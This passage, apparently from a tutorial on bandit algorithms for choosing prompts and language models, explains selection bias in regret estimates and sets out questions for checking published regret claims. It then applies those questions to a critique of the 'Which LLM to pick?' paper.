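Taking the maximum in R̂ biases it upward even when every Ĝ(i) is right on average, because the highest estimate is usually too high. Suppose all eight prompts resolve exactly 60% of the 10,000 requests, so every learner that ignores the outcomes of individual requests has a regret of 0 on average. Estimates from a 10% random share of the requests have a standard error of about 0.044, and the largest of the eight estimates is on average 0.062 above the true rate. The company would measure a regret of about 620 requests, more than Exp3's regret bound.

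The bias depends on how close the prompts are in performance. With one at 70% and seven at 60%, it is under 0.01, because the best prompt usually has the highest estimate. One remedy is to split the random share in two, pick the prompt that looks best on one half, and estimate its total with the other. The estimate is right on average for the prompt picked, though that prompt may not be the best. Using half the data gives a standard error of about 0.06.

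Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, show how large this bias can be in practice. They improved the system prompt of a mental-health chatbot over eight cycles. In each cycle, they tested up to three new prompts against the current one on real users for about 48 hours. They then adopted the prompt that most increased the share of users who returned the next day, or kept the current one if none did. The measured gains compound to 29.4%. They then corrected for selection by pulling each winner's estimate towards the average of all the arms, which reduced the total to 13.2%.

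### Questions for a published claim

Chen and colleagues found over 300 candidate papers that combine bandits with language models and kept more than 100 for their survey. Many such papers report low regret, but "regret" can mean different things.

The first step is to check whether the figure is pseudo-regret, expected regret or the regret of a single run. Some papers report another quantity. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026), which studies sending each request to one of several models, reports one learner's regret minus another's. If both regrets use the same benchmark, it cancels out, leaving the difference between the two learners' rewards. This shows which learner did better, but not how far either fell short of the best model.

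How well an algorithm appears to do can depend on the *comparator*. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) defines one regret against an oracle and another against the expert model for each type of task, and uses the second as its main measure. Taberner-Miller reports that ParetoBandit, when its budget was not a constraint, reached 96.4% of the score of an oracle that picks the best model for each prompt. The oracle averaged 0.963, and Gemini-2.5-Pro alone averaged 0.932, or 96.8% of the oracle's score. ParetoBandit therefore came within 4% of the oracle but still had a regret of about 0.004 per prompt against the best fixed model.

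*Does the proof cover the program that ran?* Many systems change the algorithm that their cited theorem covers, as EXPO did when it left out importance weighting. A bound can also depend on an easily overlooked condition. The bound of Wei and colleagues is T√(K/m), so the bound on regret per request shrinks only if m, the number of scored requests, grows with T. If the company scores 1,000 requests no matter how long the run is, the bound grows in proportion to T.

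*The number of rounds* is needed to judge whether a bound is informative, because in a short run the bound can exceed the loss from picking a prompt at random. A plot of regret over time should compare the learner with the best arm so far, not the arm that is best at the end, as Seldin instructs students. Suppose prompt A resolves 82% of requests up to request 4,000 and 58% afterwards, while prompt B resolves 70% throughout. After 10,000 requests, B has resolved more in total. A learner with 3,100 resolutions at request 4,000 is 180 behind A, the best prompt at that point, but 300 ahead of B.

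*The score* matters because a learner with low regret on a poor score may still have high regret on the outcome the company cares about. *Repeated runs* matter because the learner's draws and the sample of requests both vary. A paper should report the spread as well as the mean, and preferably the worst runs too.

Good results on any number of tables can't prove a worst-case guarantee, though, because the worst table may not be among them. A single table on which a learner's average regret exceeds the claimed bound refutes the guarantee. Seldin asks students whether experiments can evaluate algorithms for adversarial environments.

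### The questions applied to Online LLM Picker

*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the best of several language models when correct answers are expensive. Every model answers each incoming prompt. The program then requests a reference answer with a probability that is higher when the models' answers differ more and when its estimate of the best model is less certain. If it requests one, it scores every model against the reference, divides the losses by that probability, and updates exponential weights as Hedge does. Otherwise it uses the answer of the model with the highest weight.

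Turrin and colleagues measure regret against the usual comparator, the single best model over the whole stream of prompts, and average it over repeated streams. They report that their method reduces regret by a factor of up to 2.51 compared with the best competing method.

Their formula for regret adds up the losses on all prompts, but they describe the experiments as measuring regret only on the prompts without a reference. The method obtains references mainly for prompts where the models disagree, which are the prompts where choosing the wrong model does the most harm. Leaving these prompts out would lower the method's regret even if it picked no better models than a program that obtains references at random, so this may explain part of the reduction.

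The main text gives no regret bound for the method. Hedge's guarantee wouldn't directly apply, because Hedge chooses at random, while the published algorithm always uses the model with the highest weight.

The experiments could hardly show whether this matters. Turrin and colleagues built each stream by drawing prompts at random from a fixed test set, so no model's average score drifted. In such a stream, if the learner sees every model's loss, the regret from always using the model with the best record so far eventually stops growing. The paper concludes that the method "maintains performance under evolving conditions", but conditions in the streams did not change, so the experiments did not test that claim.

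The score measures how similar a model's answer is to the reference, using either shared word sequences or embeddings. This is reasonable for correcting grammar. On the arithmetic and calculus problems, though, a worked solution with one wrong digit can closely resemble the correct one, so the highest-scoring model may not be the one that is right most often.

The headline saving in references is also a maximum over ten datasets. To find a model within 0.1% of the best one's score, the method needed between 0.67% and 70.69% fewer references than the strongest competitor, with a median of 29%. To get within 2.5%, it needed fewer references on five datasets, the same number on three, and more on two. These comparisons are strict, since the strongest competitor could be a different method on each dataset, but they count only references. With 10 models and 10,000 prompts, the program also has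 to generate 100,000 answers, so the method suits a company that pays far more for a reference than for a model call.
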